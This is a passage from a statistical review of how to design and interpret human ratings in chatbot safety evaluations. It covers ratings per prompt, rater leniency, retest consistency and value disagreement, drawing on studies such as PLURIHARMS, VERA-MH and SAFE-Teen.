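Every row has the same total number of ratings and the same pool size, so only the error from the choice of prompts changes. Two models from that example typically differ by about 0.14 points. That gap is almost four standard errors with one rating for each of 1,000 prompts, but 1.5 standard errors with 20 ratings for each of 50 prompts.

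One rating per prompt is best when ratings are the only cost. If a prompt costs $c_p$ to write and a rater costs $c_r$ to score both answers, the best number of ratings per prompt is

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_p\,\sigma^2_e}{c_r\,\sigma^2_{mp}}}$$

At the earlier prices of $20 for a prompt and $1 for a rating, this comes to about four ratings per prompt. It drops to one for prompts from a log of real use, which cost almost nothing. The rule also fails if the developer cares only about a fixed list of prompts, because it can then add only ratings. A team that collects only one rating per prompt cannot tell how much its raters disagree, so it should have two people rate some of the prompts.

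Much of the cancelling depends on the same people rating both models. If 20 people rate model A and a different 20 rate model B, differences in leniency add $2\sigma^2_r/R$ to the error variance. With the pilot's leniency variance of 0.15, the standard error in the top row rises from 0.037 to 0.128. The effect is smaller when leniency accounts for less of the error. In a radiology example from *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, comparing two imaging tests takes eight readers and 2,144 readings if every reader judges every case under both tests, but 20 readers and 2,700 readings if each test has its own readers.

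### Asking for a preference

Raters can also look at both answers and pick the better one. If they prefer B with probability $0.5 + \delta$, the number of judgements needed to detect the preference is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

for a 5 per cent significance level and a 90 per cent chance of success. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the example of a model that wins 56 per cent of the time, which takes about 731 judgements. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models, 17.6 per cent of the model pairs with at least 200 judgements had a margin of ten percentage points or less.

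The formula assumes independent judgements, which is a reason to use a new prompt for each one. If two people's judgements of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, collecting five judgements per prompt multiplies the required number of judgements by 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, raising it from 731 to about 1,600. Lee also proves that when a preference is spread thinly over many kinds of prompt, no allocation does substantially better than sampling each kind in proportion to its share of use.

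Lee suggests estimating $\delta$ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements, but this is risky when the margin is small. An estimate from 50 judgements has a standard error of seven percentage points, larger than the six-point margin in the example. Planning for the smallest margin that would matter is safer.

### Raters who favour one model

The term $\sigma^2_{mr}/R$ contains neither $N$ nor $K$, so only adding raters can reduce it. It was very large in *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026). Eight language models summarised 290 Bangla sentences in emojis, and three fluent speakers scored every summary from 1 to 5 for how well it captured the emotion. The speakers' average scores were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35, but these differences in leniency cancelled in comparisons between models because all three rated every model. The speakers also differed in taste, which did not cancel. One gave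 about a third of a point more for each additional emoji and another gave no credit for extra emojis, so they favoured different models.

The mean squares were 11.85 for models, 20.25 for model by rater and 0.64 for the remainder. If calculated from the remainder alone, the standard error of the gap between two models is √(2 × 0.64 / 870), or 0.04 points, where 870 is the number of ratings per model. If calculated from the model-by-rater mean square, it is 0.22 points, and the best and worst models were only 0.34 points apart. In a conventional test over sentences, 19 of the 28 pairwise differences between models were significant, but none were significant in a test that treated the speakers as a sample of possible raters.

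Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that 27 raters would bring the generalizability coefficient to 0.80, and that three raters could not reach it with any number of sentences. The figure of 27 is optimistic because the mean square for models is smaller than the mean square for the model-by-rater interaction, which makes the usual estimate of the variance between models negative. There may be no real difference between the models for a larger panel to detect.

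Raters who share a clear rubric should differ less than these three did. But a safety rater who thinks every refusal is safe will consistently favour the more cautious model. If each of the 2,000 prompts in OpenAI's comparison had one reviewer, the standard error of the five-point gap between its models would be at most 1.1 percentage points, ignoring such differences between reviewers. If the gap varied between reviewers with a standard deviation of ten points, those differences would add a standard error of 2.2 points with a pool of 20 reviewers and 4.5 points with a pool of five.

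### Human labels as an answer key

Some evaluations instead compare two classifiers, such as automated harm filters, by how often each matches human labels. Researchers often collect several labels per item and treat the majority vote as correct. But Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough label budget, collecting one label on each of many items gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate of two yes/no classifiers.

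If a single label is correct 80 per cent of the time, wrong labels shrink the apparent gap between the classifiers to 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.60 of its true size. A majority of three labels is correct 89.6 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.79 of the gap, or 1.32 times as much. Using the same number of labels on three times as many items, with one label each, reduces the noise by a factor of √3, or 1.73, which is a bigger gain. The gain from a majority of three can never exceed 1.5, however accurate the labels are.

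The proof covers only large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt also checked billions of smaller cases by computer and found the same result. They assume that each labeller is more likely to be right than wrong and that the correct answer is the one a majority of the labeller population would give. The result can fail if unlabelled items are expensive or if labelling errors systematically favour the worse classifier.

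### Simulations that favour many ratings

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, recommend nearly the opposite. They also use human ratings as an answer key, but treat the correct answer as a spread of opinion instead of a single label. Their method has five steps.

1. Plot the ratings from a real dataset and fit probability distributions that look similar.
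2. Draw an average and a spread for each of $N$ simulated items, then draw $K$ human ratings for each item.
3. Draw $K$ responses per item from model A in exactly the same way, which makes A a perfect imitation of the raters. Do the same for model B, but shift its responses by a small amount, so that B is slightly worse.
4. Measure how far each model is from the human ratings. Compare the gap between A and B with the gaps that appear after randomly mixing their responses. The share of mixed runs with at least as large a gap is the p-value, and a p-value below 0.05 counts as detecting the difference.
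5. Repeat for other values of $N$ and $K$.

One of their measures is mean absolute error, the distance between the model's average and the raters' average on each item, averaged over all items. With this measure and a fixed total number of ratings, detection of a difference between the models kept improving up to about 100 ratings per item. Even with 1,000 items, detection took at least 25 ratings per item. When they instead counted the items on which each model was closer to the raters, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item.

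A small calculation shows why mean absolute error needs so many ratings. Suppose the ratings of an item and each model's responses to that item both have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Model A is right on average for every item. Model B is 0.2 points too high on half the items and 0.2 points too low on the other half.

| Design | A's apparent error | B's apparent error | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
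|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 1 rating each | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.014 | 0.027 |
| 40 items, 25 ratings each | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.066 | 0.033 |

With one rating per item, noise makes even a perfect model look wrong by almost a point, which hides B's small extra error. Averaging 25 ratings per item removes most of that noise, so the gap between the models rises from 0.5 to 2 standard errors. Comparing the models' overall averages would never reveal B's errors, because they cancel across items.

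In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) applied the method to categorical ratings. Their data included social media comments labelled for toxicity, DICES (chatbot conversations that a diverse panel rated for safety) and D3code (items that people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness). The table gives the smallest budget at which the test detected the worse model, with the best $K$ at that budget. Accuracy compares majority labels, while total variation measures how far apart two sets of label proportions are. The last column is the budget divided by $K$.

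| Data | Accuracy: ratings (K) | Total variation: ratings (K) | Items left for total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) | about 8 |
| DICES | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) | about 6 |
| D3code | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) | about 7 |

When the total was fixed at 2,500 ratings of toxic comments, collecting more ratings per comment made accuracy a less reliable metric for telling the models apart. In simulations, the better model scored higher in 86 per cent of runs with one rating per comment, 65 per cent with ten and 41 per cent with 100. The simulator takes the majority of each model's $K$ responses, which hides the weaker model's occasional errors. Ties also probably become common at 100 ratings per comment, because only 25 comments remain.

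Even for total variation, the case for a high $K$ is weaker than it appears from the table. In the same simulations, the better model scored higher in 86 per cent of runs with one rating per item, 77 per cent with ten and 87 per cent with 250. Confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest at five to seven ratings per item, not at 80 or more.

Korn and Welty (2026), who summarise this work for a general audience in *Building better AI benchmarks*, say that the usual three to five raters are often too few for evaluations that try to capture the range of opinion. They also state this as a general warning, which is too broad, because most of these simulations suggest that three to five ratings per item are too many for majority labels.

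### Keeping track of the raters

These simulations treat every rating as independent, as if each person rated only one item. In May 2026, Pandita and colleagues replaced the fitted distributions with multi-level resampling, which draws real ratings at random, with replacement, and can preserve the link between a rater and her ratings. They compared three ways of building a simulated dataset:

- Draw items and raters separately, and keep each rater's scores together across items. This requires a crossed dataset such as DICES, where 123 people rated all 350 conversations.
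- Draw items, then draw raters afresh for each item. This ignores who gave which rating.
- Draw whole batches, then items and raters within each batch. This suits the toxicity data, where the same few people rated a batch of 20 comments.

Model A's responses come from another draw of human ratings for the same items. Model B's come from a similar draw, with a fraction of the responses altered at random. The table shows the budgets needed for the toxicity data when that fraction is 30 per cent.

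| Measure | Ignoring who rated: ratings (K) | Resampling by batch: ratings (K) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Items on which each model is closer | 500 (4) | 2,500 (4) |
| Mean absolute difference in proportions | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |

The budget for accuracy rose fivefold, but one rating per comment remained best. With one rating per comment, 500 ratings come from 25 batches of 20 comments, each rated by one person, so they reflect about 25 independent sets of rating habits instead of 500. A larger pool of raters would address that problem better than more ratings per comment. The fivefold figure is rough because only budgets of 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 were tested, so the true increase could be anywhere from two to ten times.

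On DICES, when 30 per cent of responses were altered, keeping each rater's scores together left most budgets unchanged, although the best $K$ for mean absolute difference rose from 40 to 100. The effect on accuracy was larger when only 20 per cent were altered. With accuracy as the metric, 25,000 ratings were enough to detect the worse model when the simulation ignored raters' identities, but even 50,000 were too few when it kept each rater's scores together.

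The best $K$ for accuracy on DICES was 40 at the 30 per cent setting, whereas with the earlier simulator it was 1. Changing the simulation method therefore reversed the advice for the same conversations. The number of available raters also matters. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five raters, the results resembled those for the toxicity data, which has about five ratings per comment. Drawing 100 ratings from five people mostly repeats the same opinions, so the toxicity data cannot show what 100 different people would add.

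### Repeated rankings in machine translation

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) simulated many smaller studies by choosing subsets of real ratings. Professional translators had marked errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English-German systems and 13 English-Chinese systems. Each document had three raters, drawn from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese.

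Their measure, stable ranking probability, is the chance that a repeat study preserves the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly in the original study. Rating $n$ documents once each consistently gave more stable rankings than rating $n/2$ documents twice each. Having the same translator rate every system's version of a document roughly doubled stability for English-German, compared with assigning translations without regard to system or document. Both results agree with the paired formula.

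One weakness of the measure is that a study that finds no significant differences can never fail it. But about a dozen other measures, including ordinary correlations between rankings, supported the same recommendations. More seriously, the data had only three ratings per document, so the study could not test 20 or 100. Riley and colleagues also warn that their advice may not apply to non-expert raters.

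### Why the studies reach different answers

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the best way to allocate labels depends on the objective, which explains most of the conflict. Evaluations that compare average scores or majority labels generally do best with one rating per item. Homan, Pandita and their colleagues found large benefits from more ratings mainly when they compared opinion on each item separately. That is a reasonable way to test a model that predicts how people will react, but deciding which of two chatbots gives safer answers is a different task. Homan and colleagues suggest adapting their method to generated text by simulating the ratings each model receives, with no answer key. If the models are then compared by average rating, the paired formula applies and collecting many ratings per prompt no longer has an advantage.

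The simulations also make a small number of items look sufficient because they apply the same kind of random damage to model B, the worse model, on every item. A real model may handle most prompts well and fail badly on a few. This unevenness is the model-by-prompt variance in the paired formula, which made 50 prompts so much worse than 1,000. Six conversations might reveal uniform damage but could easily miss a weakness on questions about poisons. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge in *Forest vs Tree* that they did not explore other kinds of damage or check their recommendations by collecting new data.

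Rater expertise matters less for averages than Riley's warning suggests. Untrained raters increase $\sigma^2_e$, but for a fixed number of ratings this raises the error equally for every $K$. It changes the best $K$ only when prompts are expensive, and even then the effect is small, since doubling $\sigma^2_e$ raises $K$ by a factor of 1.4. Noisier raters do require more ratings per item when the measure compares opinion on each item.

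The multi-level simulations also draw separate raters for each model, so a rater's leniency doesn't cancel out as it would if the same person scored both models' answers. A paired study would probably need a smaller increase than the one from 500 to 2,500 ratings.

An evaluator who is interested in disagreement doesn't always need many ratings per response. The overall percentage of "unsafe" votes is an average, so one vote on each of many responses estimates it well. But to compare how often each model gives responses that at least a third of people would call unsafe, the evaluator needs many votes on each response to estimate how opinion splits. Ten votes estimate a one-third share with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and 100 votes reduce this to about five.

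## How much harm ratings vary between people and over time

A D study for a safety evaluation needs variance components from real ratings of harm. Researchers have measured differences between people fairly well, but they have much less evidence on whether one person would give the same rating twice.

### One hundred people and 150 prompts

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants imagined that an AI assistant had answered each prompt helpfully and accurately. A question about the weather in Seattle marked 0 and a question about trafficking children marked 100, and people judged everything in between by their own values. The median participant took 65 minutes, including some questionnaires, so most people averaged less than half a minute per prompt.

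To get the 150 prompts, the researchers had a language model write eleven versions of each of 5,692 existing test prompts, from harmless to blatantly harmful. They deliberately over-sampled borderline cases, aiming to draw 64 per cent of them from the middle three levels and only 2 per cent from the two extremes.

This fully crossed design, with 15,000 ratings, suits a G study well. An analyst can separate differences between prompts from differences in raters' leniency, and 100 raters are enough to measure how much leniency varies. The earlier pilot estimated a leniency variance of 0.15 from five raters, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.05 to 1.29. With 100 raters, the same estimate would have had an interval of 0.11 to 0.20. But everyone rated each prompt only once, so an analyst can't separate the remaining variance into stable differences of opinion and slips.

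Li and colleagues do not report variance components or an intraclass correlation. They report how much of the variance in ratings several regressions explain:

| Predictors | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt, such as the type of harm | 27.3% |
| Traits of the rater, such as education and politics | 2.3% |
| Traits of the rater, including combinations of traits | 6.9% |
| Prompt features and rater traits together | 30.7% |

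These figures set lower limits on two of the components. A prompt's features are the same for every rater, so they can explain only differences between prompts. Those differences must therefore account for at least 27 per cent of the variance. By the same reasoning, differences in leniency between raters must account for at least 7 per cent. The true shares are probably higher. Two people with the same education and politics can still differ a lot in strictness, so the 2.3 per cent is not evidence that the choice of rater matters little.

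Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reanalyzed the same data and divided the raters into two halves using a measure of inconsistency. The halves' average ratings differed by 13.2 points, with a t statistic of 5.31. If the test used one average per person, the standard deviation of those averages works out to about 14 points, which is a rough estimate of how much raters differ in leniency. Two panels of five people drawn from this group would typically differ by about 9 points in their average rating of the same prompts.

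Li and colleagues found that random guesses missed people's ratings by 38.6 points on average. If the guesses were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the total variance was at most about 1,360. Leniency, with a variance of 14², or 196, would then make up roughly 14 per cent of the total or more. The remainder would make up no more than about 59 per cent. These are rough figures, and anyone with the raw ratings could replace them with proper estimates.

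Even proper estimates would apply only to borderline prompts like those in the main set. The participants also rated three blatantly harmful prompts, which averaged 92, and three harmless ones, which averaged 7. In a batch split evenly between these two kinds of prompt, the variance between prompts would be about 1,820, more than the total variance in the main set, so the same people would look much more reliable.

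Li and colleagues also collected ratings of prompts rather than responses, because prompt ratings apply to any model and safety filters usually screen prompts. But a rater in a safety evaluation reads the model's response, which might be a refusal, a vague answer or a working recipe. The variance between responses depends on the model, so an evaluator has to estimate it from her own pilot. The study's estimate of how much raters differ in leniency is a more plausible starting point for a new project, at least if the new raters will also judge by their own values instead of a rubric.

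### Clinicians with a detailed rubric

Raters with the same profession, rubric and employer can agree closely. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested VERA-MH, an automated evaluation of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. They generated 90 conversations between chatbots and language models playing users. Three of six clinicians (one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists) rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had produced it.

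The clinicians judged whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and kept to the limits of what an AI should do. They rated each of these five dimensions as "best practice", "suboptimal" (flawed but unlikely to hurt anyone), "high potential for harm", or "not relevant".

The reported reliability of 0.77 is Krippendorff's alpha for unordered categories, calculated across all five dimensions together, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.71 to 0.82. It measures the reliability of a single clinician's ratings, not of the consensus of three. Pairs of clinicians disagreed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons, or 17 per cent. Alpha is one minus the ratio of that rate to the rate at which two ratings drawn at random from the whole study would disagree, which is about 72 per cent.

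The spread of cases helped to produce that 72 per cent. The users ranged from no suicide risk to immediate risk, and the clinicians used all four ratings often, from 12 per cent for "not relevant" to 34 per cent for "suboptimal". If they had rated 90 per cent of a safer chatbot's behaviour "best practice" and split the rest equally between two other ratings, the same 17 per cent disagreement would have given an alpha of about 0.08. Clinicians would probably disagree less often about a safer chatbot, but alpha could still be much lower.

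Combining the dimensions may also have raised alpha, because differences between dimensions then count as agreement about the cases. If clinicians rated one dimension "best practice" 90 per cent of the time and another "high potential for harm" 90 per cent of the time, but assigned these ratings to conversations at random, alpha would be zero within each dimension and 0.64 for the two together. The VERA-MH clinicians were not rating at random, but their alpha of 0.77 is for the dimensions combined, and agreement varied between dimensions. For guiding users to human help, the three clinicians were not unanimous 34 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent overall.

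The rubric probably raised agreement considerably by asking about 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear question about suicidal thoughts, rather than whether the conversation was safe. But the most severe item determined the rating for the whole dimension, so a difference over one item could move a rating from one end of the scale to the other. The most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which made up 27.5 per cent of disagreements. Alpha for unordered categories treats this disagreement the same as one between neighbouring ratings. Alpha stayed between 0.76 and 0.81 when the researchers took the order into account and when they corrected for a rule that filled in some ratings automatically.

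The effect of training is harder to judge because the study had no untrained group. The clinicians practised together beforehand and got feedback after every 30 conversations. Alpha was 0.81 for the first 30 conversations, 0.78 for the first 60 and 0.77 for all 90. Slight drift in the raters could explain the decline, but each batch of 30 also came from a different chatbot, and practice ratings had been less consistent for chatbots that gave longer answers.

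All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared culture and shared risk guidelines may have inflated agreement. Their agreement is good evidence that the company can train its staff to apply the rubric consistently, but clinicians from elsewhere might agree less when using it.

### Calibration problems in SAFE-Teen

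Clinicians from more varied backgrounds agreed less in a similar project. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers, using 22 safety criteria. To check an automated judge, ten clinicians rated 30 of the conversations in two calibration rounds, with three clinicians rating each conversation. They decided whether each criterion applied and, if so, whether the chatbot had met, partly met or missed it.

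Krippendorff's alpha among the clinicians was 0.55. Part of the gap from 0.77 may come from prevalence, because the criterion did not apply in most cases. But the clinicians also showed signs of real disagreement. All three gave different answers on 46 of 658 judgements (7 per cent). That happened on only one of 450 judgements in the VERA-MH study, which also had four categories.

Clinicians had two main difficulties in the calibration sessions. They found it hard to tell a partial failure from a complete one, and a clearer definition of "partly met" would help with this. They also disagreed about how actively a chatbot should ask about risk, since questions about suicide can uncover a danger but can also introduce a worry that the teenager did not have. Discussion reduced this disagreement about good care but did not remove it. Mock and colleagues, citing a study of psychiatrists, attribute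 the remaining disagreement to the clinicians' different values and training.

The two alphas were measured at different stages, so they are not a fair comparison of the rubrics. The VERA-MH clinicians had finished calibration before making the ratings used to calculate their alpha. The SAFE-Teen ratings come from the calibration itself, and the team revised its rubric afterwards. A pilot should therefore measure agreement again once the rubric is final.

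### Rating the same thing twice

None of these three studies asked people to rate the same item on a second day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did, though it measured preferences, not harm. Participants compared pairs of responses to their own queries, where one response in each pair used stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

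They picked the same response in 51 of the 75 pairs, or 68 per cent. The figure was 74 per cent where they had first called one response much better and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better. If a person has a usual choice for every pair and makes it with the same probability each time, 68 per cent agreement implies a probability of 80 per cent, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The study is small, and a second answer of "about the same" counted as a change, so the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower.

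Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar evidence on a larger scale in two existing datasets, PluriHarms and PRISM. In PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the replies. The researchers used software to find prompts with similar meanings and counted a person as inconsistent if their two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

| Dataset | Similarity required (maximum 1) | Inconsistent pairs | Typical person's share |
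|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.90 | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 0.70 | 240 of 673 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

The PRISM figure of 19.9 per cent is not a retest rate, because pairs were matched on prompts and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs also had the same response. In the other 71, people may have given different scores because one response was better. An appendix to the paper gives a rate of 54.9 per cent, based on 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, and does not explain why the two rates differ. The average gap across all pairs was 23.7 points, which fits the higher rate better. If only 19.9 per cent of pairs were inconsistent, those pairs would have to be nearly 60 points apart on average.

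In PluriHarms nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the evidence on rater consistency comes from seven pairs of near-duplicates. The researchers judged that four of the pairs differed in harm. In one pair, one prompt asks how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and the other asks the same about teenagers aged 14 to 16. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" rating gaps were in the direction the researchers expected.

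The three pairs they considered equivalent are more informative. In these pairs, 29 per cent of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17 per cent by more than 30. The wording may matter even in these pairs. For two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24 per cent of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the average ratings were 80 and 65, so the group as a whole saw a difference. By contrast, both questions about executives at Goldman Sachs averaged 6, and few people had any reason to give either a high score.

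The strongest case is a pair of questions about reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses. Their average scores were 48 and 49, but 22 per cent of people scored them more than 30 points apart. The data already excluded people who had failed an attention check, so blatant carelessness is unlikely to explain all of these gaps.

These near-duplicates also give a rough estimate, for a G study, of how much one person's ratings vary. Across all seven pairs, after removing the average difference between the two prompts, half the mean squared gap between a person's scores is about 310. That corresponds to a typical deviation of 18 points in a single rating, compared with 14 points for differences in leniency. The estimate is too high as a measure of slips, since some people had stable reasons to score the two prompts differently. But it also excludes any day-to-day change, because people rated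 both prompts in one sitting.

To examine the causes, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at the 44 PRISM cases in which the same person had given different scores to an identical prompt and response from the same model. One person had scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases (57 per cent) as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real opinion to report, and attributed another 14 to preferences that people had made up on the spot.

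The 57 per cent figure covers only repeated ratings that differed by at least 15 points, so it is not the share of all ratings, or even of all repeated ratings, that are empty. The researchers don't report how many identical repeats received similar scores. The classification also depended partly on the content of the exchange. The researchers treated a greeting as giving nobody a basis for an opinion, so it is no surprise that all 18 inconsistencies on generic content were classified as non-attitudes.

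### The labels that flipped

The paper claims that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of PluriHarms prompts. If so, a safety team could change many of the labels in its dataset just by screening its raters.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and based the filter on how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, rather than on repeated ratings or the near-duplicate pairs. They divided this variance by the variance expected if the same person's ratings were grouped at random, and counted a high ratio as inconsistency. But the dataset's creators designed the prompts within a theme to differ in harmfulness, so a careful rater should give them different scores. In the paper's statistical model, themes account for about half the variance in the ratio and individual people for only about a tenth.

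The ratio can also make strictness look like consistency, because people who rate everything near the top have little room to vary. Suppose an average person would give ten prompts scores of 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and the five most harmful prompts form a theme. Two other raters are perfectly consistent, but a strict one adds 40 points to every score, up to the maximum of 100, and a lenient one subtracts 40, down to the minimum of 0. The strict rater gives all five prompts in the theme 100, so her ratio is 0, while the lenient rater gives them scores from 20 to 60, and her ratio is 0.45.

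This could explain much of the paper's finding that inconsistent raters are more permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and a person's average harm rating as a bias in unstable judgements, but leniency alone could also produce a negative correlation.

The 18.6 per cent appears to combine two comparisons. In the detailed results, the researchers drew panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11, for a total of 28, or 18.7 per cent. Removing the inconsistent raters, as the claim describes, would change only the 17, or 11.3 per cent. The 13-point shift that the paper attributes to filtering is likewise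 the gap between the two halves, and dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

A change in 11 per cent of labels is still substantial, but PluriHarms has many prompts on which a small shift in ratings can change the majority verdict. If 55 per cent of people would score a prompt above 50, two randomly drawn panels of five will reach different verdicts 48 per cent of the time without any filtering, and two panels of 101 will still do so about 26 per cent of the time. The evidence therefore supports using larger panels, or reporting the split of opinion, more clearly than it supports removing particular raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a model trained on the labels.

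### Re-rating or new raters

Even if people's ratings change this much over time, hiring more raters is usually a better use of money than having each rater score everything twice and averaging the scores.

Suppose repeat ratings show that the pilot's residual variance of 0.65 consists of 0.35 for stable differences in how people read a response and 0.30 for changes between occasions and other error. If $K$ raters each score a response $T$ times, the relative error variance is

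$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{0.35}{K} + \frac{0.30}{KT}$$

A second rating from the same person reduces only the last term, while a rating from a new person reduces both. With the pilot's variance of 0.40 between responses, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Ratings per response | Relative error variance | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters, once each | 3 | 0.217 | 0.65 |
| Three raters, twice each | 6 | 0.167 | 0.71 |
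| Six raters, once each | 6 | 0.108 | 0.79 |
| Three raters, any number of times | No limit | At least 0.117 | At most 0.77 |

Six raters who score everything once produce as many ratings as three who score everything twice, but with about a third less error. They also do better than three raters who repeat the task any number of times, because repetition doesn't average out a rater's stable quirks. The advantage is larger when the absolute level of the scores matters, because adding raters also reduces the error from differences in leniency.

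Re-rating can be worthwhile when new raters are expensive. If recruiting and training someone costs $100 and each rating costs $1, having each person rate twice gives less error for the same money only when each rater would score fewer than about 43 responses. That might apply to a small panel of specialists, or to a field with no more specialists to hire. The formula also assumes that changes between occasions are independent across raters. If six people all work on a day when everyone is stricter, they will share the error, so spreading the work over several days is worthwhile.

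A few repeats are still useful in a pilot, because without them researchers can't tell how much of the 0.65 is passing variance. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per person. At least 20 other items should come between the two ratings, which should preferably be in different sessions. In their example, a 5 per cent repeat adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Five raters with 20 repeats each would provide 100 pairs of scores, enough to estimate the passing part of the variance with a standard error of about 14 per cent of its value.

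## Disagreement that comes from values or group differences

Raters can disagree about a response because they want different things from a chatbot. A D study treats this disagreement as error and averages over it, along with differences in how strict or careless raters are. Some researchers think this is a mistake, and the most direct evidence for their view comes from three psychiatrists.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

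In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. Four language models wrote 90 responses each. The psychiatrists practised with the rubric together for 90 minutes and then worked alone, without knowing which model had written each response. They scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

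The ICC in the table is the absolute-agreement form for one rater, and the last column applies the Spearman-Brown formula to it.

| Factor | ICC | Mean, rater A | Mean, rater B | Mean, rater C | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 42 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 21 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 18 |
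| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 16 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 16 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 12 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 11 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 10 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 | 11 |

The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations, where scores differed from the panel's mean by 0.602 points on average. The average difference was 0.598 points for suicidal ideation and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest of any topic. Seven of the ten most disputed responses concerned suicide or self-harm. The gap between suicide and ADHD was 0.137 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.26, so the psychiatrists did disagree more about suicide than about ADHD, but probably not dramatically more.

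In interviews afterwards, A said the first question was whether a response could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure. C stressed cultural context and how little information a chatbot has about the user. C gave a high score for boundaries only if the chatbot said it was an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

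Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. The interviews make that believable for boundaries. But only one psychiatrist represented each philosophy, so we can't tell whether the differences come from the philosophies or the individuals. Another psychiatrist who stresses cultural context might not share C's rule about disclaimers. Each psychiatrist also rated each response only once, so we don't know how much of the disagreement came from carelessness.

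### How far to trust the projections

The pooled figure of 11 raters is too low for most of the factors. Pooling apparently treats each of the 2,880 combinations of response and factor as a separate object, so agreement that some factors usually score higher than others raises the measured reliability. The eight separate ICCs average 0.21, which would require 16 raters.

The interval for the pooled ICC, 0.245 to 0.293, corresponds to between 10 and 13 raters. It is probably too narrow to account for the effect of choosing different psychiatrists. On boundaries, the three raters' means give a leniency variance of about 0.82, but with only three raters, the 95 per cent interval for that variance runs from 0.22 to far more than a five-point scale permits. If the variance were 0.22 and the other components stayed the same, 18 raters would be enough instead of 42.

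Most of the 0.82 leniency variance comes from C. A and B differ by only 0.28 points on boundaries, and a variance based on that gap alone would be 0.04, which would require about 11 raters. A plan to hire 42 psychiatrists would therefore depend on how C read one question in the rubric.

### What a negative alpha means

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, with an interval entirely below zero. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as structured disagreement, in which one rater systematically scored low when another scored high. A constant difference in strictness between raters can also produce a negative alpha.

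Observed disagreement compares two raters on the same response, so it contains all the variance in leniency. Expected disagreement compares any two ratings in the dataset, and with $K$ raters, one pair in $K$ comes from the same person, whose leniency cancels. With squared distances and many responses, this gives

$$\alpha \approx \frac{\sigma^2_i - \sigma^2_r/K}{\sigma^2_i + \sigma^2_e + (1 - 1/K)\,\sigma^2_r}$$

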